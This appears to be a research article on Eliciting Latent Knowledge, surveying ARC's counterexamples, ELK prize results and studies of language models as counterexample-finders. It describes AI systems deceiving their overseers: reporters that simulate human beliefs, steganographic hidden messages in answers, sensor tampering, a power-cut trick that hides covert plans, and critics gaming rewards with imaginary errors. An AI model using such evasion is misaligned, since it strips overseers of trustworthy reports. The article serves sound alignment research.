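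One idea is to install extra sensors that the predictor never has to predict, and show their readings to the labellers. The human simulator can also predict those readings, since an AI might detect the sensors or infer their locations from the developers' past behaviour. Developers could instead train a model to predict what any sensor would show from a description of it, then ask about sensors that don't exist. But the model was trained only on descriptions of real sensors. If it can detect that a sensor doesn't exist, it may infer that something odd has happened to the dataset and predict accordingly.

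Developers could also investigate afterwards, for instance by building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is empty. This fails if the AI has tampered with whatever records the result. If the AI designs the experiment, it could also make the experiment itself do the tampering, so developers could not tell from a suspicious result what had happened before the experiment.

One might therefore call a situation suspicious only if a *short* series of actions makes it look wrong. Christiano supposes that an AI can spend $10N + 100$ steps on tampering that takes $N$ steps to undo. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10. He says that after 1,100 steps of tampering, undoing it takes longer than tampering from scratch, but by his formula undoing it takes 100 steps, fewer than the 200 needed to tamper from scratch. The objection does work with larger numbers. After 3,100 steps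 of tampering, undoing it takes 300, so the most thoroughly corrupted state looks safer than a normal one.

The last idea is that covert tampering may begin with the same steps as clumsy, visible tampering, so people could become suspicious when they see those steps. Christiano imagines an AI that installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. If anyone changes one action to make the tampering visible, the power goes off and no tampering happens, so people see nothing similar to the covert plan.

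### The ELK prize

For its contest in early 2022, ARC condensed these counterexamples into nine features that a test case could have. Six describe how the predictor's model of the world differs from the human one, for example by being arbitrarily larger. The other three describe tampering that people can't notice, expose afterwards or recognise by analogy. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC asked for strategies that work when all nine hold, or an argument that some of them are impossible or inconsistent with each other. An entrant could win $5,000 without solving ELK by forcing the breaker to add something new to the test case. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered, if the idea was promising enough or if breaking it took a new idea.

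The announcement also gave entrants a general method for breaking proposals, which was to assume that "you get what you train for" and look for a case where the model chooses its answers purely to minimise the proposed loss.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. The contest eventually received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC was surprised by how much the entries overlapped. People working on ELK evidently tend to reach the same ideas, so a language model that produces a known objection hasn't necessarily copied it.

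**Hidden messages** defeat the most popular family of prize-winning proposals. ARC listed 16 people or teams in this family, more than in all the other prize-winning families combined. These entrants wanted to train a helper model that uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and to reward the reporter when the helper does well. They hoped honest answers would be the most useful.

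But the reporter can hide information in its answers (steganography). It can vary the wording without changing the meaning, or use its answers to questions that people can't answer as a code. ARC thought that a reporter could essentially always do this, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed this way. Better proposals stripped out the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. Against these, the reporter can describe a complete world that fits everything people can see, and encode the message in unobservable details, such as events on the dark side of the moon or even whether any tampering took place. The reporter may not be able to do this efficiently in general, so ARC counted the possibility as a further pessimistic assumption about the world and awarded these proposals prizes.

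**Disguised human simulators** defeat two simpler families of proposals. Some entrants rewarded reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening. A bad reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's internal state to pick at random among the worlds that people would consider possible. Other entrants penalised reporters that developers could easily convert into predictors of human behaviour. A human simulator with scrambled code would avoid this penalty and could still be simpler than the direct translator.

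**The predictor may lack the structure** that a proposal relies on. Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round, and ARC lists him under the strategy of requiring the reporter to be continuous. Imagine a series of scenarios in which a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the world has hardly changed, so developers could penalise sudden switches. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answer would then have to switch suddenly as well.

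Other entrants restricted how much of the predictor the reporter could see. If developers fix the visible part in advance, the relevant fact may be somewhere else. If they choose it at random, any part big enough for honest translation may also be big enough to simulate a human. If the reporter chooses, it may be able to work out what people will believe from less information than it needs to find the truth. ARC noted that this last counterexample had the same structure as the one about late variables but wasn't technically the same, and found it somewhat ambiguous whether to award a prize.

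A related proposal was to compress the predictor's state, keeping enough information to answer questions but discarding whatever reveals what people will believe. The best compression might use the human simulator, though ARC wasn't sure this was computationally feasible.

Demski's entry was based on **hypothetical changes**. Developers suppose a different answer to some question, make the smallest change to the predictor that produces that answer, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could monitor one small part of the predictor for signs of interference. The smallest change would then be to write the hypothetical into that part, and the reporter would give the answers that a person imagining the hypothetical would give.

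**Gradual training** produces a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, starting with one so simple that answering honestly is the easiest strategy to learn. ARC connected this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system that starts out honest will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates. However, a predictor may acquire a fundamentally different way of predicting that has little influence at first. The reporter then needs an entirely new translation, and simulating a human may be simpler.

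**Borrowed human reasoning** lets the predictor pass some of its work to another AI that reasons as people do. The hope is that the predictor will have to describe the situation honestly to get useful help. But the predictor could instead describe a fictional room where a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The other AI would then do the calculation to work out what happens next in the room.

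**Better evaluators** would provide labels of increasing quality, in the hope that the reporter learns to extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but can still be fooled. If developers label each example with the evaluator's quality and then ask for a level that never occurred in training, the model may behave badly at that level. A similar objection applies to the ideal evaluator in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, so a language model that raised it against that paper would be adapting an argument from 2022.

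*Is ELK enough?*, joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, questions the goal itself. It describes cases in which even the direct translator would answer that the diamond is in the vault regardless of where it really is, although the plan contains all the information needed to find it. This objection applies to any strategy that aims to produce the direct translator.

| Proposal family | Known counterexample | Source |
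|---|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | The human simulator fits the same labels | Christiano and colleagues |
| Operator labels the data | Better inference from what people know | Christiano and colleagues |
| AI helps people do science | Gradient descent may learn more cheaply | Christiano and colleagues |
| People adopt the best predictive model | Its concepts may not match theirs | Christiano and colleagues |
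| Penalise complexity | Translation grows with the predictor | Christiano and colleagues |
| Penalise computation time | Simulating people may be faster | Christiano and colleagues |
| Penalise use of late variables | Beliefs may be predictable before the truth | Christiano and colleagues |
| Penalise working with many predictors | The reporter checks which predictor it has | Christiano and colleagues |
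| Penalise inconsistency | The reporter learns to look consistent | Christiano and colleagues |
| Extra or imagined sensors | The simulator predicts real ones; imagined ones confuse the model | Alignment Research Center, reply to early proposals |
| Later experiments | Tampering affects the result, or the experiment tampers | Alignment Research Center, reply to early proposals |
| Compare with visible tampering | Any small change stops the tampering | Alignment Research Center, reply to early proposals |
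| Reward varied answers | Random choice among possible worlds | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
| Penalise easy conversion into a predictor of people | Scrambled human simulator | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
| Reward usefulness to a helper model | Hidden messages | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
| Require continuity | The predictor's own state may not be continuous | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
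| Restrict access to the predictor | Facts have no fixed place, or beliefs need less information | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
| Compress the predictor's state | The compression simulates people | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
| Test hypothetical changes | The reporter reads the change as an instruction | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
| Train a series of reporters | A new way of predicting appears | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
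| Borrow human reasoning | A fictional situation gets the work done | Alignment Research Center, prize results |
| Extrapolate to better evaluators | The reporter imitates one who can still be fooled | Alignment Research Center, prize results |

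## How a language model is set to work as a breaker

People found the counterexamples above by playing the game and reading contest entries. To hand the search to a language model, a researcher has to turn the rules of the game into instructions that specify what the model may assume, what it must return and who argues back. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, on definitions, proofs, code and scientific papers. Apparently nobody has published a trial of the whole procedure on alignment proposals.

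### Ought's version of the task

When Ought announced its prize in April 2022, it used ELK as one of two sample tasks. Each task in its dataset had a context, an input type and an output type, and could also include a list of information the model must not use. For the ELK task, the input was the ELK report and a conversation between a researcher and an assistant.

In the sample, the researcher asks for an idea that isn't in the report. The assistant suggests rewarding the reporter when its answers are useful to a helper model, as many entrants for the ELK prize had proposed. In this version, the helper might guess the predictor's activations (the numbers that make up its internal computation). The researcher then asks, "How could this idea fail?"

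Ought also wrote the answer it hoped a model would give, which was the objection about hidden messages. If the reporter is asked whether the dark side of the moon is hotter or cooler than average right now, it could answer "hotter" when a certain neuron's output is above zero and "cooler" when it isn't. This answer might give the helper more information about the activations than a true answer would.

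Ought set a low bar, counting a model as useful if some of its criticisms were broadly correct, even if others were wrong or incoherent. But the model was not allowed to use web data from after 8 March 2022 or, specifically, ARC's prize results. Those results contain the same objection, so a model trained on them could have repeated it from memory.

### Working the objection out in full

Ought's answer contains the idea for a counterexample but leaves out most of the story, such as why the owner of a diamond should care about the moon. In the SmartVault, it may also fail the requirement that the model knows its answer is wrong. A predictor that only forecasts what the vault's camera will show may never compute the temperature of the moon, and then even the direct translator would have nothing to report. The breaker therefore needs questions whose answers the predictor uses in its forecasts.

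A version with all four parts might go like this:

1. Test case: the predictor works out how each plan would affect the vault, including tampering that no human could detect. People label only the questions they can answer. For each plan, the reporter also answers 100 yes-or-no questions that nobody can check, such as whether the thief used the north door, and the helper uses those answers to guess the predictor's activations.
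2. Intended behaviour: the reporter answers every question with what the predictor has inferred.
3. Bad behaviour: where people would be confident of an answer, the reporter gives that answer. Everywhere else, it says "yes" if a particular activation is above zero and "no" if it isn't.
4. Reason for selection: both reporters fit the labels, but the coded answers tell the helper more.

If a plan swaps the diamond for a fake that fools everyone, the bad reporter says the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has inferred the swap. If people would be unsure, the answer is just another piece of code. Either way, the owner doesn't find out what happened.

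A little information theory makes the last part precise. An answer that is "yes" with probability $p$ carries on average

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. Suppose the honest answer to each of the 100 questions is "no" 90% of the time. Each honest answer then carries about 0.47 bits, so all of them together carry at most 47. The signs of 100 unrelated activations, each positive half the time, carry 100 bits. If the reward grows with the information that the helper receives, training favours the code. The Alignment Research Center makes the general point that coded answers can carry more information unless the true answers are already as unpredictable as possible.

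The builder can reply that coded answers will contradict each other. For example, one of the reporter's answers might be that the thief came through the north door, and another that the north door stayed shut all night. Developers could ask many related questions and penalise contradictions. They could also leave out questions unrelated to the vault, such as those about the moon.

The breaker now has to hide the code in a consistent story. Suppose the video doesn't show how the thief got in, and people would find every combination of door, time and tool equally plausible. With four doors, eight times and two tools, there are $4 \times 8 \times 2 = 64 = 2^6$ possible stories. The reporter can use the signs of six activations to choose one, then answer every question as if that story were true, so its answers never conflict. Honest answers would carry as much information only if the real thief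 was equally likely to have used each of the 64 combinations. If people thought some doors more likely than others, the reporter could choose those doors more often.

A good builder would then ask whether this still works in a realistic vault. Sixty-four stories are easy to list, but the answers to thousands of questions constrain each other, and finding a consistent story that spells out a given message might take more computation than answering honestly. So the breaker must specify a set of facts that vary freely, that neither the video nor the other answers settle, and that the reporter can use as a code with little computation. Tampering might supply such facts, because people who suspect it can imagine many ways it could have happened. If a language model produces only the objection that "the reporter could use steganography", it has skipped the part that the builder would dispute.

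### What the model receives and returns

The breaker's prompt in *The Counterexample Game* contained only the name of a concept, its current definition, and a request for a concrete, realistic scenario that the definition would misclassify. That was enough because models and people already know roughly what a friend or a game is. An alignment proposal, however, rests on assumptions that a model can't guess. For ELK, the prompt would have to say that the labels contain no errors, that training may use only a little extra computation, and that a reporter that says "banana" in 2022 doesn't count as a counterexample. It should also say whether the builder claims that the proposal works in the worst case or only that it probably works. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* allows both claims, and a far-fetched story counts for less against the second. These instructions follow from the rules of the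 game, but nobody seems to have tested how much they help.

One contributor to Ought's dataset suggested a task that could prepare proposals for a breaker. A model would restate a proposal as a "training story", which says what kind of model developers want and why training should produce it. The contributor's example was Microscope AI, a plan to train a model only to make predictions and then learn from the concepts inside it. The plan assumes that the simplest network that predicts the data will be a pure predictor and will use concepts people can understand. A breaker can attack that assumption directly once it is written down.

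A researcher may also want to restrict what the model can look up, as Ought did. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds such a restriction into the search tool of two agents trained on academic peer review. InternReviewer criticises papers and can find only work published at least 120 days before the submission deadline. InternAdvocate writes the authors' rebuttals and can find work published up to 90 days after the deadline. The restriction controls what the agents retrieve but not what the underlying model learned earlier, so it would only partly enforce Ought's ban on the prize results.

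The model should return either a story with all four parts or a statement that it didn't find one. Without the second option, it will probably object even when it has no good objection. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to judge proposals for research papers. When the prompt told them to be aggressive, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini rejected nearly all the sound proposals, even ones whose finished papers had won special distinctions at conferences. With a milder prompt, GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound proposals and only 1% after the researchers had inserted severe flaws in the methods, but models still approved too many proposals with subtler flaws that had arisen naturally. A breaker may be harder to push into a false objection than a model judging research plans, because it has to write out a full story. But a mild prompt could easily miss the flaws that matter in alignment proposals, because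 most of them are subtle.

### Repeated attempts and a second instance

One attempt may miss a flaw that the model is capable of finding. If each attempt finds it with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then $n$ attempts find it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 5\%$ chance of finding a counterexample, 64 attempts have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The real figure would be lower because attempts by the same model share its blind spots. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a model check mathematical proofs repeatedly and found that more checks made it more likely to catch a real error. On the hardest problems, they ran 64 checks on each candidate proof. For an alignment proposal, a researcher could extend this method naturally, though the extension is untested, by telling one instance to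 attack the labels, another the penalty and another the cost.

A second instance of the model can then argue as the builder. This is better than having one instance play both parts in a single response. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

*The Counterexample Game* used a second instance only to repair the definition. Its instructions forbade switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or just listing exceptions, and a builder of alignment proposals could use much the same rules. However, the second instance had to make a repair even if the counterexample was wrong, whereas the ELK game lets the builder dispute the counterexample first. InternAdvocate is closer to the ELK game in this respect, since it answers a reviewer's criticisms point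 by point. But answering a review is easier than the builder's job, because a rebuttal can succeed by being polite and well referenced.

The builder must also defend a sound proposal against mistaken criticism. Language models often abandon correct answers when criticised. *ReCrit* (2026) trains against this by comparing a model's answers before and after criticism. It rewards the model for correcting a wrong answer or keeping a right one, and penalises it for abandoning a right one. This improved accuracy on scientific questions with known answers, but there is no answer key for which ELK proposals deserve defending.

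Many attempts will produce many versions of the same story. Duplicates could be identified by comparing why training selects the bad behaviour in each story and asking whether one repair would stop both. Comparing the wording won't work, because a model can move a story from a vault to a hospital without changing the argument. For example, a reporter could hide a message in its choice of synonyms or in its word order. A builder who allows only "yes" and "no" stops both, so they count as one counterexample. The code hidden in a consistent story survives that repair, so it is a separate counterexample. ARC did this sorting by hand when it grouped contest entries that faced the same difficulty.

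### Attacking a family or a single version

In the ELK game, the breaker attacks a whole family of strategies before attacking any detailed version. For example, Christiano and colleagues left open how developers would train AI assistants to help people do science, and which measure of complexity they would penalise, because they thought their counterexamples covered essentially every choice.

A language model could work in the same order. The researcher gives it the rough idea and asks for a counterexample that uses only what all versions have in common. Another instance then looks for a version to which the counterexample doesn't apply. ARC received several versions of the proposal in Ought's example. In some, the helper guesses the predictor's activations, and in others it predicts future observations or tries to protect the sensors. The counterexample applies to them all, because the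 reporter can encode whatever the helper needs. But its simplest form, in which the reporter varies its wording, doesn't apply to versions that let the reporter answer only "yes" or "no".

A successful attack on a family of proposals is more useful than an attack on one, since it saves the builder from trying one version after another. But it is also easier for a model to be vague when attacking a family. For example, "The reporter might learn to game the reward" applies to every proposal in the family and to nearly every proposal outside it. A researcher can test such a claim by picking two or three very different versions and asking the model to write out the full story for each. If the model can't, the general claim was too broad by Christiano and colleagues' standard.

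Starting with one detailed version of a proposal makes sense if the builder has already answered the known objections to the family it belongs to. The details give the model something definite to attack, and a reader can check the model's counterexample against the text. But the model may find only a flaw in the wording that the builder can fix in a sentence. With many attempts, the model can attack both the version and the family, but the researcher should tell it which to attack each time and label the results accordingly. Otherwise, the builder may abandon the whole family because of an objection that is fatal to only one version.

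### How developers train models to criticise

A researcher can do all this by prompting a general-purpose model, but developers also train models specifically to find faults. *Critique-RL* (2025) traces this practice to work from 2022, including that of Saunders and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to criticise summaries, some of which the models had written themselves. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. According to *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with its help did better than people without it 60% of the time.

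OpenAI later replaced this approach with a code reviewer that can read a whole software project and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that a model with these abilities caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms even without special training, and that training improved it further. A breaker might likewise do better if it can read the full proposal and the papers the proposal builds on, though it has no code to run.

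The main difficulty in training a critic is deciding what to reward. Shao and colleagues first had experts give each proof a score $s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded the checker for predicting a score $s'$ close to it:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This left a loophole, because the checker could describe an imaginary error in a proof that deserved 0, predict 0 and receive the full reward. So Shao and colleagues trained another model, a meta-verifier, to rate whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the reward by that rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, so that imaginary errors earned little or nothing. The average rating of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself produced those ratings, and the checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. The loophole would be worse for ELK. Every proposal so far has failed in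 the worst case, so a breaker rewarded for saying "this fails" could be right every time without understanding any of the proposals.

Other developers reward a critique if it helps a model revise its work. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) judges critiques only by comparing the revisions. *Critique-RL* also rewards the critic for telling good answers from bad ones. However, a capable model may improve its answer whatever the critic says, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique was relevant.

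*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. A model judge reads the original, the critique and the revision together and assesses whether the weakness was real, whether the writer followed the advice and whether that aspect improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way beat a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. The paper also found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better to a judge but, on average, helped the same writer hardly any more than those of smaller critics.

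Rewarding a critic for successful revisions suits an editor better than a breaker. The most valuable counterexample may be one that no revision to the proposal can answer, like the human simulator, which defeated a series of attempts to fix the training data. A critic trained this way could learn to avoid such objections and point out small flaws that the builder can patch.

*RLAC* (2025) is closer to the builder–breaker game. A critic model identifies the worst failure it can find in another model's output, an external check determines whether the failure is real, and the two models train against each other. The method worked for factual text and code, where such checks exist. In mathematics, *Learning to Disprove* (2026) fine-tunes one model to propose a counterexample and another to prove formally that it is one. One of the problems it uses was made by removing a condition from a mathematical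 statement, and the task is to find a case in which the rest is false. Exercises for a breaker could be made the same way, by removing a proposal's safeguard against a known counterexample. For instance, if the builder in the worked example stops penalising contradictions, the simple code works again as a counterexample, and the model should be able to find it.

Developers can also use human critiques to train a breaker. Su and colleagues collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from machine learning conferences, and rewarded their agents for resembling the experts and for citing papers the agents had retrieved. That avoids relying on a model judge, but a breaker trained to resemble earlier critics would tend to repeat known objections. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead extracts general criteria from human critiques and uses them to train on examples that have no human critique. This may suit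 alignment better, because few counterexamples have been published but the standards behind them are fairly clear. One criterion could be whether a counterexample explains why training would prefer the bad reporter.

The best critic for training a model may not be the best one for people to use. Trębacz and colleagues accept an oversensitive critic during training, where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, but for code review they want one that people can trust. They also warn that a model trained to satisfy its critic may become overcautious. A builder trained against an oversensitive breaker might learn to write proposals so vague that no particular objection applies to them.

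## How often models' counterexamples hold up

A breaker's usefulness depends on how many of its counterexamples are valid. Nobody appears to have published that figure for alignment proposals, though a few people have described what happened when they gave a model a problem from alignment theory. The best measurements come from a study of ordinary concepts like "friend" and "game".

### Trials on alignment theory

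In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, that people who don't understand alignment can't hand the work to an AI, because they couldn't tell good work from bad or notice when it had gone wrong. One reader replied with a small demonstration, pasting about eight paragraphs of the ELK problem into ChatGPT, asking for solutions, and then asking how an unaligned SmartVault system might defeat them.

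ChatGPT's main suggestions were to train the AI to explain its actions and compare the explanations with the sensor data, and to test the sensors in controlled scenarios. It then listed four ways to defeat its own suggestions:

- The AI gives plausible explanations that are false or incomplete.
- It tampers with the sensors.
- It crafts inputs that fool the mechanism for checking it.
- It behaves as if it were aligned while pursuing its own goals.

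No expert graded this list. The reader said that neither the solutions nor the failures were new, and presented the exchange only as a proof of principle. Another commenter thought the exchange illustrated Wentworth's point.

None of the four is a counterexample by the ELK standard. Sensor tampering is the problem the builder started with. The other three describe what a misaligned AI could do, but not why training would produce one. This is partly due to the question, which included an instruction for ChatGPT to assume an unaligned system.

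Someone who knows ELK could turn the first item into a counterexample by adding that people rate the explanations during training and can't tell a believable false explanation from a true one, even with the sensor data. But this is the human simulator counterexample again, and the person has supplied the hard part of the argument.

The reader concluded only that people could have used ChatGPT to brainstorm if ARC's contest had still been running, because the judges could have checked ChatGPT's entries just as they checked everyone else's. That seems right, but one exchange with a model from early 2023 is little evidence of how many of the entries would have held up.

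Another trial involved a theorem, which makes the result easier to assess. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a theorem about latent variables, which summarise what two observed quantities have in common. Ideally, either quantity alone tells you as much about the latent variable as both together, and the two quantities are independent once you know the latent variable. They claimed, roughly, that if a latent variable meets these conditions with only small errors, so does a copy drawn using only one of the quantities. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a counterexample in which one of the copy's errors was more than ten times as large as the original errors.

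Lorell proved a new version of the theorem that measures the errors differently and in which no error for the copy is more than five times the sum of the original errors. A commenter asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write code that would look for a counterexample. The code checked four examples, then ran gradient descent from random starting points, and found no counterexample. As a control, the commenter gave Claude the original, false theorem, once in the same conversation and once in a new one. Both times Claude reported counterexamples.

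This is encouraging, since Claude objected to the false theorem and not to the proved one. But the commenter hadn't read the code, and rounding errors can easily produce a false counterexample here, which is why Gillen and Harwood had switched to symbolic computation. One of the theorem's authors said they had seen similar counterexamples and attributed them to numerical error. So Claude was right that the original theorem was false, but its counterexamples may not have been genuine. This case is also easier to check than an ELK proposal, because a program can test a numerical bound directly but can't test whether a proposal would produce an honest reporter.

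The remaining reports describe everyday experience. In *ai for agent foundations etc*, a discussion from March 2026, a theorist said that a colleague tried to pass work to language models about once a day. The models did best when they found a relevant known fact. Occasionally they combined several such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, the theorist found them "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that didn't make sense together. This report deserves some weight because it draws on daily attempts, but nobody kept count of the results, and models have improved a lot since March. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC's researchers now use "extensive AI assistance", but he doesn't say how often its output is correct.

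### A controlled study on definitions

In *The Counterexample Game*, the philosopher Daniel Drucker and the linguist Kyle Mahowald had models look for counterexamples to definitions of ten nouns and ten verbs. Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each word, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". The models then alternated between giving counterexamples and repairing the definition, which produced a chain of definitions for each word.

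In the self-play chains, Claude Opus 4.5 took every turn for 10 rounds. In the mixed chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Half the chains of each kind were "with history", meaning that the models saw every earlier counterexample and repair. In the other half, they saw only the current definition. Each of the 20 concepts had six self-play chains and six mixed ones, for a total of 1,200 self-play rounds and 6,000 mixed rounds.

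A counterexample was valid if it showed that the definition was too broad, including something that isn't an instance of the concept, or too narrow, excluding something that is. It was invalid if the definition already gave the right answer, or if the scenario was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. Opus 4.5 judged all 1,200 counterexamples from self-play and a sample of 1,800 from the mixed chains.

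Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy also judged 60 of the self-play counterexamples. These came from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of chains without history, and the raters couldn't see which round each was from. The raters accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

Five raters and 60 items give 300 human verdicts to compare with Opus's. Drucker and Mahowald report 108 disagreements. In 96 of them Opus accepted the counterexample and the human rejected it, and in only 12 was it the other way round. Together with the two acceptance rates, that is enough to fill in the whole table:

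| | Human accepted | Human rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

Human raters agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. Filtering these counterexamples with Opus would have removed few good ones, but human raters would still have rejected the remaining ones more than half the time.

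The humans also disagreed with each other a good deal. Raw agreement is a poor guide to this, because two people who each accepted a random 32% of the items would still agree on about 56% of them ($0.32^2 + 0.68^2$). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the ten pairs of human raters, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. Drucker and Mahowald call this fair to moderate, though the pair with the lowest kappa agreed barely more than expected by chance.

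Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and individual humans, and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. So Opus agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other, despite accepting almost twice as many counterexamples. It seems to have judged which ones were better much as the humans did, but with a lower threshold for accepting them. The importance scores also support this interpretation. Opus and the humans scored each counterexample from 1 (a trivial edge case) to 5 (a fundamental flaw), and Opus's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the human consensus.

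### What the raters accepted and rejected

The starting definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". A model gave the counterexample of a professional poker player who is stressed and isn't enjoying the game. All five humans and Opus accepted the counterexample, since poker is still a game when a player isn't having fun.

The raters all rejected a counterexample to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity. The counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The raters rejected it because closeness is relative, and two miles can be close in the countryside. The model had interpreted the definition more narrowly than its wording required.

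A breaker could make the same mistake with the first ELK strategy, which trains the reporter on easy questions. It might object that people will mislabel a quiet scene in which someone has secretly swapped the diamond. But the builder used "easy" to mean questions that people can answer correctly, which excludes this scene.

Another proposed counterexample for "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five humans said that this isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausible that it is. Opus accepted the counterexample and claimed that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage all supported its view. Some readers will agree with Opus, but the appeal to authority adds little because the question is how competent speakers use the word, and most of the humans used it differently.

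Opus's explanations generally looked more thorough than the humans'. Opus almost always quoted clauses of the definition and suggested refinements. The humans often wrote only a few words, such as "classic!" or "seems totally fine", and were more likely to say they weren't sure. Someone who read only the explanations might well think Opus was the better judge.

Sometimes the disagreement came from an ambiguous definition. One definition of "accuse" involved saying that "someone did something wrong". In the counterexample, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five humans accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition covered her remark. The fifth noticed that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing which is in fact wrong, or saying both that they did it and that it was wrong.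 Alignment proposals are longer and less familiar than a definition of "accuse", so a breaker and a builder will often have to agree on what a proposal means before deciding whether it fails.

### Why more rounds didn't help

As the chains went on, fewer of the counterexamples were valid. These are Opus's verdicts:

| | Opus 4.5 self-play | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Valid in round 1 | 69% | 48% |
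| Valid in rounds 2–3 | 42–50% | – |
| Valid late in the chain | 17–30% (rounds 6–10) | 9% (round 50) |
| Valid overall | 36% | 21% |
| Valid with history | 35.0% | 16.7% |
| Valid without history | 36.0% | 18.0% |

*The Counterexample Game* reports an average of 21% across chains with and without history, but a figure below 21% for each kind, so the three figures are inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but all three figures are low.

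Drucker and Mahowald advise reading all of these rates as upper limits on what humans would accept. One can make a rough guess at the human figure for self-play. If humans had accepted 47% of the counterexamples that Opus accepted and 10% of those it rejected, as they did in the sample of 60, they would have accepted

$$0.36 \times 0.47 + 0.64 \times 0.10 \approx 0.23$$

or a little under a quarter. This assumes that the later rounds, which nobody but Opus judged, would have followed the same pattern.

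Some decline in the share of valid counterexamples was inevitable, because the starting definitions had obvious faults and the first repairs removed some of them. The prompt also asked for a counterexample every time, so a model that had found nothing good still had to write something. If the definitions had become almost perfect, the share would have fallen towards zero however good the models were.

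The later definitions probably still had faults that the models weren't finding. In the mixed chains, Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, though a five-point scale might miss small improvements. Meanwhile, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and its conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5.

Bad counterexamples also led to bad repairs, because the repairing model couldn't reject them. Overall, 36% of counterexamples were valid, so more than six of the ten repairs in a typical self-play chain responded to an objection that Opus would have rejected. When the objection was valid, the repair often just added another exception to a growing list, even though the instructions forbade that. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models may have treated length as a sign of quality.

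Drucker and Mahowald broke the definitions into separate requirements and tracked each one through the self-play chains. Some were stable, such as giving up resentment, which nearly every chain for "forgive" included. Models removed other requirements to answer one counterexample, then put them back to answer another. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles, instead of merely having knowledge, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain.

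Showing the model the earlier rounds evidently isn't enough to stop this. Chains with history produced no more valid counterexamples than those without, and in the mixed chains the quality of the definitions changed in much the same way with or without history. It might help to have the model say why a condition was added before removing it, but the study didn't try that.

The acceptance rate also depended heavily on the concept. Opus accepted 55% of the self-play counterexamples for "neighbour" and 52% for "forgive", but only 15% for "cheat" and 12% for "mistake". These differences were fairly consistent from chain to chain, so they aren't just noise. The rate averaged about 50% for the four concepts that were easiest to attack and 18% for the four hardest, so a study that used only one of these groups would have given a very different impression of the same model.

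Drucker and Mahowald offer several possible reasons. Some concepts may be harder to define, and a definition that keeps changing is harder to attack. A model may also have learned fairly good definitions of lying, consent and knowledge from its training data, because philosophers have written a great deal about them. These factors would matter for alignment proposals too, so a single success rate would mean little without a list of the proposals tested.

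### What carries over to alignment proposals

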